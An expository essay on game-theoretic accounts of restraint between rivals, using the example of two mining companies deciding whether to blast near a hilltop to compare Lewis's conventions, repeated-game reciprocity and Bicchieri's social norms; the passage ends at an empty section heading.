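# Self-enforcing conventions and internalized moral norms as sources of restraint

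## Restraint between rivals as a game

Restraint means not taking a possible action that would bring the actor some gain. Rivals practise it more often than one might expect. Competing firms leave some tactics unused, and hostile neighbours leave some weapons unused. An actor may hold back because it expects its rival to hold back and neither side would gain by breaking the pattern alone. Such a pattern is self-enforcing, and it is a convention if people follow it because they expect others to, where another pattern was possible. An actor may also hold back because of a moral norm, a rule it follows from conviction, whatever others do or expect. Social norms lie between these cases. People prefer to follow a social norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think people should.

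Whether a rule rests on expectations or on conviction matters when circumstances change, because the two kinds of rule may break down at different points. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the comparison exact.

### One table for two rivals

Suppose two mining companies work opposite sides of the same hill. Either could start blasting in the soft rock near the top, which would bring up more ore but raise the risk of a landslide onto both mines. Why would either company hold back, if no authority governs them and each must choose before it knows what the other has chosen?

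A payoff is a number that represents how much an actor values an outcome. The payoffs below include money and safety but not moral feelings. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the company that chooses the row, and the second is the payoff for the company that chooses the column.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| **Go ahead** | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

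If both hold back, the hill stays safe and each gets 4. If both go ahead, each gets 2, since the extra ore makes up for only part of the danger. A company that holds back alone gets 0 because it bears the risk without getting any extra ore. A company that goes ahead alone gets T, the temptation payoff. The other payoffs, 4, 2 and 0, are usually called the reward, the punishment and the sucker payoff, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). T is a variable because the price of ore can change while everything else on the hill stays the same. The game is quite different when T is 3 than when it is 5.

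### T = 3, the assurance form

When ore is cheap, a company whose rival holds back gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by going ahead. Its best reply, the choice that gives it the most given what the rival does, is therefore to hold back. If the rival goes ahead, the company gets 0 by holding back and 2 by going ahead, so its best reply is to go ahead too.

Each company's choice is therefore a best reply to the other's in two cases, when both hold back and when both go ahead. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. It is self-enforcing in the sense given above, since neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A convention under David Lewis's 1969 definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is a special case of a Nash equilibrium.

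This kind of game is usually called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone keeps to his post, while any one of them could run off after a hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who has done much to bring the game back into social philosophy, writes in *The Stag Hunt* (2001) that the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will choose. The game is also called the assurance game, which fits the mining companies better because each is willing to hold back but wants to be sure the other will too.

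Whether a company does better by holding back depends on the probability, *p*, that it gives to its rival's holding back. Holding back yields 4 if the rival does the same and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. Going ahead yields 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds. A company that thinks the odds are even expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from going ahead, so it goes ahead. This result depends on the sizes of the payoffs, while the earlier ones depended only on their order. Skyrms reaches the same result with slightly different numbers, in which a cautious hunter who has no idea what the other will do goes after the hare. A company that looked only at the worst possible outcome would also go ahead, since its worst payoff would then be 2 instead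 of 0.

So both companies can end up with 2 even though neither wanted to take advantage of the other. Both would have preferred 4, but they don't get it because they don't trust each other.

### T = 5, the temptation form

Now suppose the price of ore rises, so that going ahead alone brings 5. A company then gets 5 rather than 4 by going ahead if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival goes ahead. Going ahead is the best reply in both cases, so a company no longer needs to predict what its rival will do. In the only equilibrium, both go ahead and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back.

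This is the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners, held in separate cells, a reward for confessing. The conflict is sharper than in the assurance form because trust does not help. A company that is certain its rival will hold back is, if anything, surer that it could get the 5 by not holding back itself.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ by one payoff, and a small change in circumstances can turn one into the other. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, shows this kind of change with David Hume's example of two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they face a stag hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. If each man instead has his own pair of oars, both are very tired, and no hot dinner awaits them on the far shore, they face a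 prisoner's dilemma, because both would still like to get across but each would rather not row, whatever the other does.

The two forms also lead to different outcomes when the second company sees the first's choice before making its own. At T = 3, the first company holds back because it expects the second to see this and do the same, preferring 4 to 3. Both get 4. At T = 5, the second company would respond to restraint by going ahead, so the first, foreseeing this, goes ahead too. Better information about a rival's conduct can thus secure restraint in the assurance form, but not in a single round of the temptation form.

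Restraint can fail even when only one rival is tempted. Suppose one company has T = 5, the other has T = 3, and each knows the other's payoffs. The company with T = 5 goes ahead whatever the other does. The other can work this out, so its best reply is to go ahead as well, even though its own payoffs gave it no reason to go ahead first.

### Meeting again

Rivals usually meet more than once. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The colleagues did not simply defect in every round. Nash commented that this result did not settle what would be rational in a single round.

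Skyrms's 2001 lecture gives a simple way to see how repetition changes the game. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so the expected number of rounds is 2.5. A company can always go ahead, or it can play what Skyrms calls Trigger, holding back until its rival goes ahead and then going ahead in every later round. At T = 5, two Trigger players each get 4 a round, for an expected total of 10. A company that always goes ahead against a Trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 8. Against a rival that always goes ahead, a Trigger player gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 3, while a company that also always goes ahead expects 5.

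Each strategy is the best reply to itself, since a company gets 10 rather than 8 by matching a rival that starts by holding back, and 5 rather than 3 by matching one that always goes ahead. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms notes that the prospect of future rounds turns one problem of cooperation into another. A company that expects its rival to go ahead regardless still has no reason to start by holding back.

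### Expectations and conditional preferences

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) distinguishes two beliefs that often occur together. An empirical expectation is the belief that sufficiently many others will conform to a rule, while a normative expectation is the belief that sufficiently many others think one ought to conform. A person's preference for following the rule is conditional if she prefers to follow it only when she has certain expectations of this sort, and unconditional if she prefers to follow it in any case.

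Ana, Ben and Chloe share a bathroom and have different reasons for wiping the sink after they use it. Ana likes a clean sink, but one person's wiping makes little difference if the others leave it dirty. She wipes because she expects the others to, so an empirical expectation is enough for her. Ben would be content with a dirty sink. He wipes because the others do and because he believes they think he should, so his preference depends on both an empirical and a normative expectation. Chloe thinks it wrong to leave dirt for somebody else to deal with, and would wipe the sink even if nobody else did.

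Ben's normative expectation is a belief about the others' opinion of the rule, which he may privately find fussy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes such beliefs from personal opinions because, in many experiments, what people think others approve of has affected their conduct, while their own opinion of the rule has not.

Expectations can also be mistaken. In a 1972 study that the same entry cites, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Any who refused in order to conform would have been deferring to disapproval that hardly existed. The threshold for "sufficiently many" also differs from person to person, so the same news about others' conduct may change one flatmate's behaviour but not another's.

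### Like behaviour, unlike sources

Ana, Ben and Chloe all wipe the sink in their flat, so a visitor would see no difference in their behaviour until something changed. If the others stop wiping it, Ana and Ben each stop too, while Chloe carries on. If the others keep wiping it but Ben learns that nobody would mind if he stopped, only Ben stops.

People can behave alike without following a shared norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tooth-brushing, which nearly everybody does in the morning but nobody does on condition that the neighbours do it too. A theory that defined norms as regular behaviour could not distinguish this habit from a shared rule of fairness. People may also feel bound by a norm they rarely act on. According to a 1972 report by Turnbull, starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts, and hunted alone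 so that they would not have to share their prey. Someone counting acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that there was no norm of sharing, but the effort people put into avoiding occasions to share suggests that they still felt bound by one.

The mining companies' motives are harder to infer than the flatmates', because at T = 3 restraint requires no norm, only a confident expectation that the rival will hold back too. A company that cares only about its payoffs holds back if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will. A company whose directors fear the industry's disapproval also holds back, as does one whose directors think that endangering miners is wrong. We would expect ten years of restraint on the hill from any of these companies.

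Restraint at T = 5 is somewhat more informative. In a single round, payoffs alone cannot explain it, since going ahead yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does. But the prospect of later rounds could explain it, as could a social or moral norm, and an outside observer may not know the value of T.

The payoffs in the table, including T for going ahead, leave out any feeling that going ahead is wrong. Bicchieri and Sontuoso likewise put the material payoff in one term of their formula and the pull of the norm in another, so that either can change while the other stays fixed. Theorists can instead count the directors' feelings as part of the payoff, and some think they must, because in their view rational players could never solve a "problem" of cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma. On that description, a company that held back at T = 5 because its directors would have hated themselves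 for going ahead really faced a lower T and was playing an assurance game. But then a company that held back for lack of profit and one that held back out of conscience can have the same payoff, which hides the difference between them.

Observed restraint alone does not show which of the two sources produced it. Two companies may both have held back for years at T = 3, one because it trusted its rival to hold back and the other because its directors believe that blasting is wrong. If the price of ore then rises and T becomes 5, or if the price stays the same but the rival starts to blast, whether each company still holds back, and for how long, depends on the source of its restraint.

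## Conventions and the expectation that others will hold back

David Hume observed in 1740 that two men in a rowboat, who make good headway only if they pull together, do so without exchanging any promise. He thought that people come to respect one another's property in much the same way. A farmer leaves his neighbour's goods alone because doing so serves his own interest, provided that the neighbour does the same. Each acts, in Hume's words, "upon the supposition that something is to be performed on the other part". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* recounts Hume's view that such conventions would disappear if people did not know what to expect of one another.

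The farmer's respect for property is a case of restraint that rests on an expectation about what others will do. Two rowers can keep a fast rhythm or a slow one, as long as they keep the same one. When more than one option would work, people can come to expect the same one because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that such an option could even be uniquely bad, so long as people notice what is unique about it and expect one another to notice.

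Past success can also make an option stand out. For about a decade, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, cut off every local call after three minutes. If both parties rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rang back. Having the other party ring back would have worked almost as well, but once enough people followed the rule, everyone had a reason to keep following it.

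The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that people have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, since the others may choose something else. The objection is fair for two strangers in New York, but it is weaker for the residents of Oberlin, who had years of evidence about what the person at the other end would do.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis's definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a situation that keeps recurring. He finally settled on a version that allows occasional exceptions, but later discussion has mostly concerned a stricter one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. On the stricter version, the regularity is a convention if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge in the group, meaning roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

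- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if at least all but one had followed it.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all of these conditions. American drivers keep right, expect others to, and share an interest in not colliding. A driver who sees everyone else keeping right wants to do the same, and wants any remaining driver to do so too. Driving on the left would also have worked, as it does in Britain. Police fine those who drive on the wrong side, but Lewis thought this made no important difference, because a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would do so too, with or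 without police. He also thought conventions tend to become norms backed by reproach, but his definition does not require them to.

The mining companies at T = 3 are a harder case. Suppose both hold back and expect each other to. Each company prefers to keep holding back, since it gets 4 rather than 3, and prefers that its rival do the same, since otherwise it gets 0. So each wants both to conform. But their preferences are less alike than those of drivers. When one company goes ahead alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, a gap almost as wide as the widest in the table. Lewis wanted such gaps between players to be small compared with some of the differences between outcomes.

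The condition about an alternative is harder to meet. The obvious alternative is that both companies go ahead. If its rival goes ahead, a company prefers to go ahead too, but it would rather the rival held back, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. Both going ahead is therefore not a possible convention in Lewis's sense. If this is the only alternative, holding back is not a possible convention either.

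Seumas Miller raised the same difficulty about the stag hunt. A hare hunter does not care whether the other man also hunts hares, so hare hunting fails the test, yet hunting stag together looks like a convention. Miller concluded that a convention need not have a conventional alternative. One could instead weaken the condition to require only that the alternative be self-enforcing. Both going ahead at T = 3 meets this weaker condition.

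Another answer is that companies always hold back from something specific, such as blasting above the tree line or above an old wall a little lower down. If either line would keep the hill safe, each company would want both companies to use the same one, because a company that stopped at the wall would treat any blasting above it as a breach. Choosing between the lines is then much like choosing which side of the road to drive on, even if choosing between restraint and blasting is not.

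### How sure a company must be

At T = 3, a company that holds back gains 1 if its rival holds back too and loses 2 if the rival goes ahead. Holding back therefore makes sense only if the rival is at least twice as likely to hold back as to go ahead, which gives the two-thirds threshold.

A driver who cares only about choosing the same side as the other driver should keep right if she thinks the other will probably do the same. In another of Lewis's examples, a player gets 3 if both players take a risky option but loses 26 if he takes it alone. The safe option gives him 1 if the other also chooses it and 0 otherwise. He needs to be at least 90 per cent sure that the other will take the risk before it is worth taking himself. Lewis treated the confidence needed as a measure of how hard a pattern is to achieve, since weaker expectations are easier to produce.

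Relying on others to hold back is even harder when there are more of them. Lewis imagined a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who keeps whatever arrives if even one does not. Lewis would have kept his $10. Companies on the hill face a milder version of the problem. Suppose there are eleven, and any one of them going ahead does as much damage as the rival in the table. Each company must then be two-thirds sure that all ten others will hold back. If it thinks they are equally likely to hold back and will act independently, it must be about 96 per cent sure of each.

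### Why the temptation form falls outside

In a single round at T = 5, holding back is never the better choice, however confident a player is that others will hold back. Mutual restraint is therefore not an equilibrium, so it cannot be a convention on Lewis's definition.

Mutual blasting cannot be a convention either, although it is an equilibrium. Lewis based his account on what he called coordination equilibria, in which nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. When both companies blast, each gets 2 but would have got 5 if the other had held back. Lewis gave the prisoner's dilemma as his example of an equilibrium that fails this test. Its players have nothing to coordinate, since each has the same best choice whatever the other does.

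This seems right for a single round, but rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain restraint, and the economist Robert Sugden argues that their practice can be a convention too. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two academics exchange houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but they can keep both houses in order if each looks after the other's house as long as the other does the same, retaliates for a fixed number of rounds after a breach, and accepts retaliation for his own breaches. Lewis's definition excludes this convention of reciprocity because the academics do not always want each other to conform to it. One who has left a mess by mistake would much prefer that his colleague did not retaliate.

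### The weight of the next round

Reciprocity works only if the future matters enough to the companies involved. The simplest case is Skyrms's Trigger strategy, in which a company never forgives a breach. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now. *w* is less than 1 if the company is impatient or if there may be no next round.

If both companies play Trigger and neither breaks the pattern, each gets 4 in every round, worth

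4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 4/(1 − *w*).

A company that breaks the pattern gets T now and 2 in every later round, worth

T + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = T + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Holding back is at least as good when 4/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (T − 4)/(T − 2).

At T = 5 the next round must count for at least a third as much as the present one. Someone who goes ahead gains 1 extra now but loses 2 in every later round, so even a fairly short future is enough to discourage this. If *w* reflects only the chance of another round, a weight of one third means an expected total of one and a half rounds.

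This condition assumes that each company is certain the other plays Trigger. With a 60 per cent chance of another round, as in Skyrms's example, a company gains 2 by playing Trigger against another Trigger player and loses 2 by playing it against a rival that always goes ahead, so it needs to be only half sure of meeting a Trigger player. When the weight is exactly one third, the gain is zero and the company would have to be certain. The more a company cares about the future, the less sure of its rival it needs to be.

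Trigger's defect is that a single accidental blast ends restraint for good. Sugden's rule allows for accidents, but it requires the company that caused one to accept punishment. Suppose that retaliation lasts one round. The offender must hold back while its rival goes ahead, getting 0 now and 4 in the next round. If it goes ahead as well, it gets 2 now but still faces a round of punishment, so it gets 0 in the next round if it submits then. Accepting at once is better only if 4*w* is at least 2, so *w* must be at least one half. On these payoffs, a forgiving convention requires a longer expected future than an unforgiving one.

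### Vanderschraaf's wider definition

Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who works on game theory, proposed a definition that covers such cases. He calls an arrangement conditionally self-enforcing if each person has a decisive reason to do her part when she expects everyone else to do theirs, but some would have a decisive reason to depart from it if their expectations were different. The arrangement is a convention if these facts are also common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this change to Lewis's account as not very sweeping, since it amounts to dropping the condition that people want one another to conform.

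On this definition, restraint between the mining companies is a convention at T = 3. It is also a convention at T = 5 if they meet repeatedly, play Trigger and give the next round a weight above one third. Restraint is not a convention in a single round at T = 5, because expecting the rival to hold back gives a company no reason to hold back too.

Vanderschraaf also lets people tie their conduct to an outside signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. If nobody can gain by ignoring the signal, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 from meeting at the one she prefers, 1 from meeting at the other and 0 from eating alone. If they choose separately and at random, then in equilibrium they often miss each other, and each gets only two thirds on average. If they both follow the same coin toss, they always meet,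 and each averages 1.5. Skyrms (2023) notes that some correlated conventions give everybody a higher payoff than any convention Lewis allows, and that people learn them in laboratory experiments.

Possession can serve as a signal between rivals. Sugden considers a rule under which whoever already holds a disputed item fights for it and the newcomer gives way. The newcomer's restraint is self-enforcing as long as fighting would leave him worse off than giving way, though he would prefer the owner to give way. However, no signal can produce restraint in a single round when T = 5, because a company told to hold back would do better by ignoring the instruction, whatever its rival did.

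### Does restraint need common knowledge?

Lewis and Vanderschraaf both require common knowledge, and critics including the economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Richard Moore have attacked this condition in Lewis's account. Taken literally, it seems to require an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which nobody has. Some coordination involves no such beliefs. Honeybees, as Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention*, direct one another to nectar by dancing, and an individual bee may have little alternative but to respond as it does. Lepore and Stone conclude that the dance is not a convention in Lewis's sense, but the dance does show that a self-enforcing pattern can last without anyone reasoning about it.

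The same is possible on the hill. Suppose many companies meet in random pairs at T = 3, and whichever way of acting has the higher average payoff becomes more common. If a share *p* hold back, those companies average 4*p*, while the rest average 2 + *p*. Restraint spreads if *p* is above two thirds and dies out if it is below. This is the threshold derived earlier, but it now applies to what companies do rather than what they believe. Such models come from biology, and critics such as H. Peyton Young doubt that they suit human beings, who act on beliefs and desires. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which people playing small signalling games behaved much as such a model predicts.

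Lewis's defenders can reply that he never required the endless series. He remarked that people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order, where a first-order expectation is about what somebody will do and a second-order one is about what somebody expects. His definition of common knowledge starts from a public state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds. This state of affairs indicates to everyone that the others have reason to believe it holds, and that the fact in question is true. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, stress that this definition differs from later theories of common knowledge. Two managers who meet on an untouched hillside have reason to believe a great deal about each other's beliefs, even if neither works it out.

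Tyler Burge's objection is harder to answer in this way. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that they still speak it by convention. If he is right, people can follow a convention while thinking that they have no choice.

So common knowledge is probably not necessary for restraint, but restraint can fail without it. Suppose the company on the north side of the hill knows that its southern rival has T = 3 and would hold back if it trusted the northern company. The northern company thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that its rival trusts it. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to the northern company and going ahead 2.6, so it goes ahead. Restraint fails because the northern company is unsure whether its rival trusts it, even though neither company wants to exploit the other or is mistaken about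 the other's payoffs.

Lewis thought that people with a coordination problem need only tell one another what they intend to do, without promising anything, because each will then want to do what he has led the others to expect. A person who feels bound by a promise, however, may keep it whatever the others do. Lewis regarded a promise that strong as removing the coordination problem rather than solving it.

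The feeling may also fade while the behaviour stays. In another of Lewis's examples, four campers agree that each will look for firewood in a different direction. At first they may keep to the agreement because they gave their word. Years later they have forgotten it, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced one of them. Each still searches in a different direction because he then has that ground to himself.

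### More and less conventional

Lewis allowed that a group could satisfy his conditions to different degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman go further, arguing that a pattern can be more or less arbitrary, depending on factors such as how likely it was to arise and how likely it is to last. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor agrees, and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. O'Connor's *Convention for One* (2026) describes convention as a vague category with clear and borderline cases, and treats stability as a matter of degree too. A woman who always feeds her cats before bed could switch to mornings tomorrow, while a country that drives on the right would find it very hard to change sides.

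Calling restraint a convention is informative even if everything is a little conventional. A given company either would or would not go on holding back if it stopped expecting its rival to, even if "convention" has no sharp boundary. Thinking in degrees also shows a weakness of restraint at T = 3. In the model of randomly paired companies, if every starting share of companies holding back were equally likely, restraint would take over in only one case out of three, whereas each of two equally good sides of the road would take over in half.

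### What a convention needs from the world

Companies that rely on each other's restraint must agree on what counts as restraint, and past practice may not settle it. Suppose that Ann rang Bill yesterday, the line went dead and Ann rang back. Today Bill rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Following the precedent could mean that Ann rings back, as she did yesterday, or that Bill does, because he made the original call. Lewis used a case like this to show that a precedent can be ambiguous. Two companies that have never used dynamite near the top of the hill have the same problem when someone invents a quiet drill that breaks soft rock just as well. They may have been avoiding dynamite or avoiding the soft rock, and until now they didn't need to say which. A rule against any work above the old wall would be less ambiguous.

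The companies must also be able to see what each other does. The condition for Trigger applies only if a company notices a breach before the next round. If at T = 5 a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the offender gets 5 twice before its rival responds, and restraint is worthwhile only if *w*² is at least one third, which means *w* must be at least about 0.58. If it stays hidden for three, *w*³ must be at least one third, and *w* at least about 0.69. Companies with a 60 per cent chance of meeting again could therefore keep up their restraint if breaches stayed hidden for two rounds, but not for three.

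At T = 3 the companies would not need to meet again, provided that each was confident enough of the other. At T = 5 the future has to matter to them, and their dealings must have no known end. If both companies know that their leases expire after ten years, neither has anything to lose by going ahead in the tenth. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Sugden's academics avoid the problem because their arrangement has no fixed last summer. If one of them announced that he was retiring next year, the other would have less reason to wash the dishes before leaving.

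## Social norms and the expectation of being judged

Suppose the two academics who exchange houses know this summer's exchange will be their last, so neither risks losing a future one. One of them still washes the dishes because he believes his colleague is also leaving a clean kitchen and would think badly of him if he didn't. He is following a social norm. A convention can't explain his behavior, because a man who cares only about his own comfort has no reason to clean someone else's kitchen, even if he expects to find his own clean.

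The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined social norms exactly in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her view, a convention solves a coordination problem that people already have, whereas a social norm applies where their interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Game theorists call such situations, including the prisoner's dilemma, mixed-motive games.

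### Bicchieri's definition

On this definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people in it know that the rule exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it in those situations provided that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule, and the normative expectation is that enough others think they ought to follow it.

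Some people need a third belief, that the others prefer them to follow the rule and may punish or reward them. Bicchieri calls this a normative expectation with sanctions.

Bicchieri calls an expectation normative when "ought" means that a person has an obligation. American drivers think that other drivers ought to keep right, but this "ought" is not normative if they mean only that it would be foolish not to. When people think that whoever cuts a cake ought to cut equal slices, the "ought" is normative because they mean that unequal slices would be unfair.

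Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anyone following it. Suppose everyone in a block of flats knows of a rule against noise after midnight and would keep to it if the neighbours did, but each believes the neighbours don't. The rule is a social norm in that building even if it is noisy there every night. A convention cannot exist unless people follow it, because it is a regularity in what people do.

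People who have the right expectations may act on them for different reasons. Some fear punishment, some want to please, and some accept that others' expectations are legitimate. The first two reasons apply only if somebody is likely to notice. The third can explain why a traveller tips at a roadside diner to which she will never return. Bicchieri points out that the same traveller may leave nothing in a foreign country, even where the bill does not include service, which suggests that she is not simply following a personal rule about tipping.

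Sanctions are less dependable than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, so everybody would rather somebody else did it. The entry also describes a problem with repeated prisoner's dilemmas that applies to the mining companies. In the table, a company can punish the other for going ahead only by going ahead itself, so an observer who sees both companies blasting can't tell which is breaking the norm and which is enforcing it.

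### Putting the norm into the payoffs

Bicchieri also represents norms with a utility function, a formula for how much a player values each outcome once the norm counts as well as the material payoff. In words, a player's utility is her material payoff minus a penalty for any breach of the norm. In symbols,

U = π − *k*L.

Here π is the player's material payoff and L is the most that anyone loses through somebody else's breach. The number *k*, which is never negative, measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. A player with a *k* of 0 cares only about material payoffs.

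Suppose that the norm on the hill is to hold back if one's rival does. At T = 5, a company that goes ahead alone reduces its rival's payoff from 4 to 0, so L is 4. If both hold back, nobody has broken the norm. Nobody has broken it if both go ahead either, because it requires restraint only towards a rival that shows restraint. If both companies have the same *k*, the table becomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
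|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | −4*k*, 5 − 4*k* |
| **Go ahead** | 5 − 4*k*, −4*k* | 2, 2 |

The victim of a breach also loses 4*k*, because in Bicchieri's formula a person sensitive to a norm dislikes suffering a breach as well as committing one.

Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back if 4 is more than 5 − 4*k*, or *k* is above one quarter. If *k* is one half, going ahead alone is worth 3, as it was when ore was cheap, and each company does best by doing whatever its rival does. The norm has turned the temptation game into a coordination game with two equilibria, although the price of ore has not changed.

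The new game still differs from the assurance game at T = 3, because a company that holds back alone now gets −2 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above four fifths, compared with two thirds when ore was cheap. Companies that are more sensitive to the norm need less confidence that the rival will hold back, and at *k* = 1 the threshold is two thirds again. The threshold stays above one half however large *k* becomes, so even a company that is very sensitive to the norm must think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

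### Back to the original game

A company can't observe its rival's *k*. Bicchieri therefore assumes that a follower of the norm doesn't know whether the other player also follows it or sees only the original prisoner's dilemma. The follower has to estimate the probability of each, and revise that estimate after seeing what the other player does.

Suppose that the northern company has a *k* of one half and is 90 per cent sure that its southern rival follows the norm. Companies that follow the norm hold back except for an accidental blast one year in twenty, and other companies always blast. The northern company thinks there is an 85.5 per cent chance that its rival will hold back this year, which is just high enough for it to hold back itself. The southern company blasts. This could have been an accident, but the northern company now thinks there is only about a 31 per cent chance that its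 rival follows the norm, so it blasts the next year.

Bicchieri describes this as going back to the original game. A player who stops expecting others to comply no longer prefers to comply herself, so she again chooses according to the material payoffs. Losing the normative expectation can have the same effect. Suppose the northern company is certain that its rival will hold back, but learns that nobody on the hill thinks blasting is wrong any more. It compares the 5 it would get from blasting with the 4 from holding back, as it did before there was a norm, and blasts. At T = 3, certainty that its rival would hold back would have been enough to make it hold back too.

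Larger groups can tolerate a few breaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imagined community with strict norms of honesty. Its members can shun a single newcomer who cheats, but if a large band of thieves moves in, people gradually stop expecting honesty from one another and see no reason to be honest themselves. The entry also reports Bicchieri's view that people who have learned a norm in a small group carry it into new situations as a default, and drop it only when its disadvantages clearly outweigh its benefits. The norm may therefore last for a while after the expectations that supported it have become false.

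### From convention to norm

Some social norms began as conventions. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, set out Lewis's reasons for thinking that reproach tends to follow a breach of convention. If a group has a convention of acting in a certain way, then the following holds for most of its members:

1. She has reason to believe that acting in this way will serve her own preferences.
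2. She has reason to believe that it will serve the preferences of most of the others.
3. She has reason to believe that most of the others have reason to expect it of her.
4. These are reasons why she ought to conform, unless something outweighs them.
5. Most of the others have reason to believe that conforming would serve her preferences, and that she has reason to know what they prefer and expect.
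6. If they see that she has not conformed, they will therefore be surprised and will tend to explain her conduct in a way that discredits her.
7. They will then tend to reproach, punish or distrust her.

The argument works fairly well on the hill when ore is cheap. If the southern company blasts while its rival holds back, it gives up 1 and costs the northern company 4. The northern managers know that their rival could have worked this out, so they will probably think it careless or malicious. In a single round at T = 5, however, the first premise is false, because holding back would not serve the southern company's material interests. The price of ore is then enough to explain the blast. The northern managers may still be angry, but Lewis's argument doesn't show why they should be.

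Margaret Gilbert objects that breaking a convention may usually attract reproach without reproach being part of what a convention is, just as weddings usually have a cake but a couple can marry without one. In her view, people who share what she calls a social convention ought to conform to it, other things being equal. If she is right, an account on which reproach is merely likely leaves out something essential.

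Robert Sugden explains the moral force of a convention through resentment. If one of the academics leaves his colleague's kitchen spotless but comes home to a filthy one, he resents his colleague, because he had come to rely on finding it clean and is now worse off. Most people dislike being resented in this way, so they acquire a reason to keep to the convention beyond whatever they gain from it. This explanation can apply even when the offender gains from breaking the convention, because the victim's resentment depends on what he expected and what he lost, and he may lose just as much. It does not apply where people have no expectation of a clean kitchen, since a dirty one would not disappoint them.

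In his analysis of conventions, Sugden assumes a "natural aversion" to acting against what others prefer and expect. Bicchieri replies that people may feel this towards friends and family but care much less about strangers, and that they need norms most among strangers. She thinks a norm can survive where nobody is watching only if enough people find the others' expectations reasonable. This seems right for the mining companies, which are competitors. Their managers may dislike being resented by people they know socially, but this could hardly restrain a company whose rival has its head office abroad.

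Bicchieri's account of how conventions become norms starts from the harm a breach does to others. A trader on a stock exchange who makes the wrong hand signal loses a sale, and the other traders don't much mind. A driver on the wrong side of the road endangers other people, and they blame him for it. Hunters who have a convention of hunting stag may similarly begin to punish those who leave to chase hares, especially if the party is so small that one desertion loses the stag.

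Other conventions become norms because of what people think they show about a person. In medieval Europe a peasant could blow his nose on the tablecloth, but others would have despised a nobleman who did so, because table manners marked his class. Foot-binding in China may have begun with a dancer at the imperial palace. It spread to all but the lowest classes as a sign of modesty, until a family that refused to bind its daughters' feet could not expect to find them husbands.

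### Are norms and conventions different in kind?

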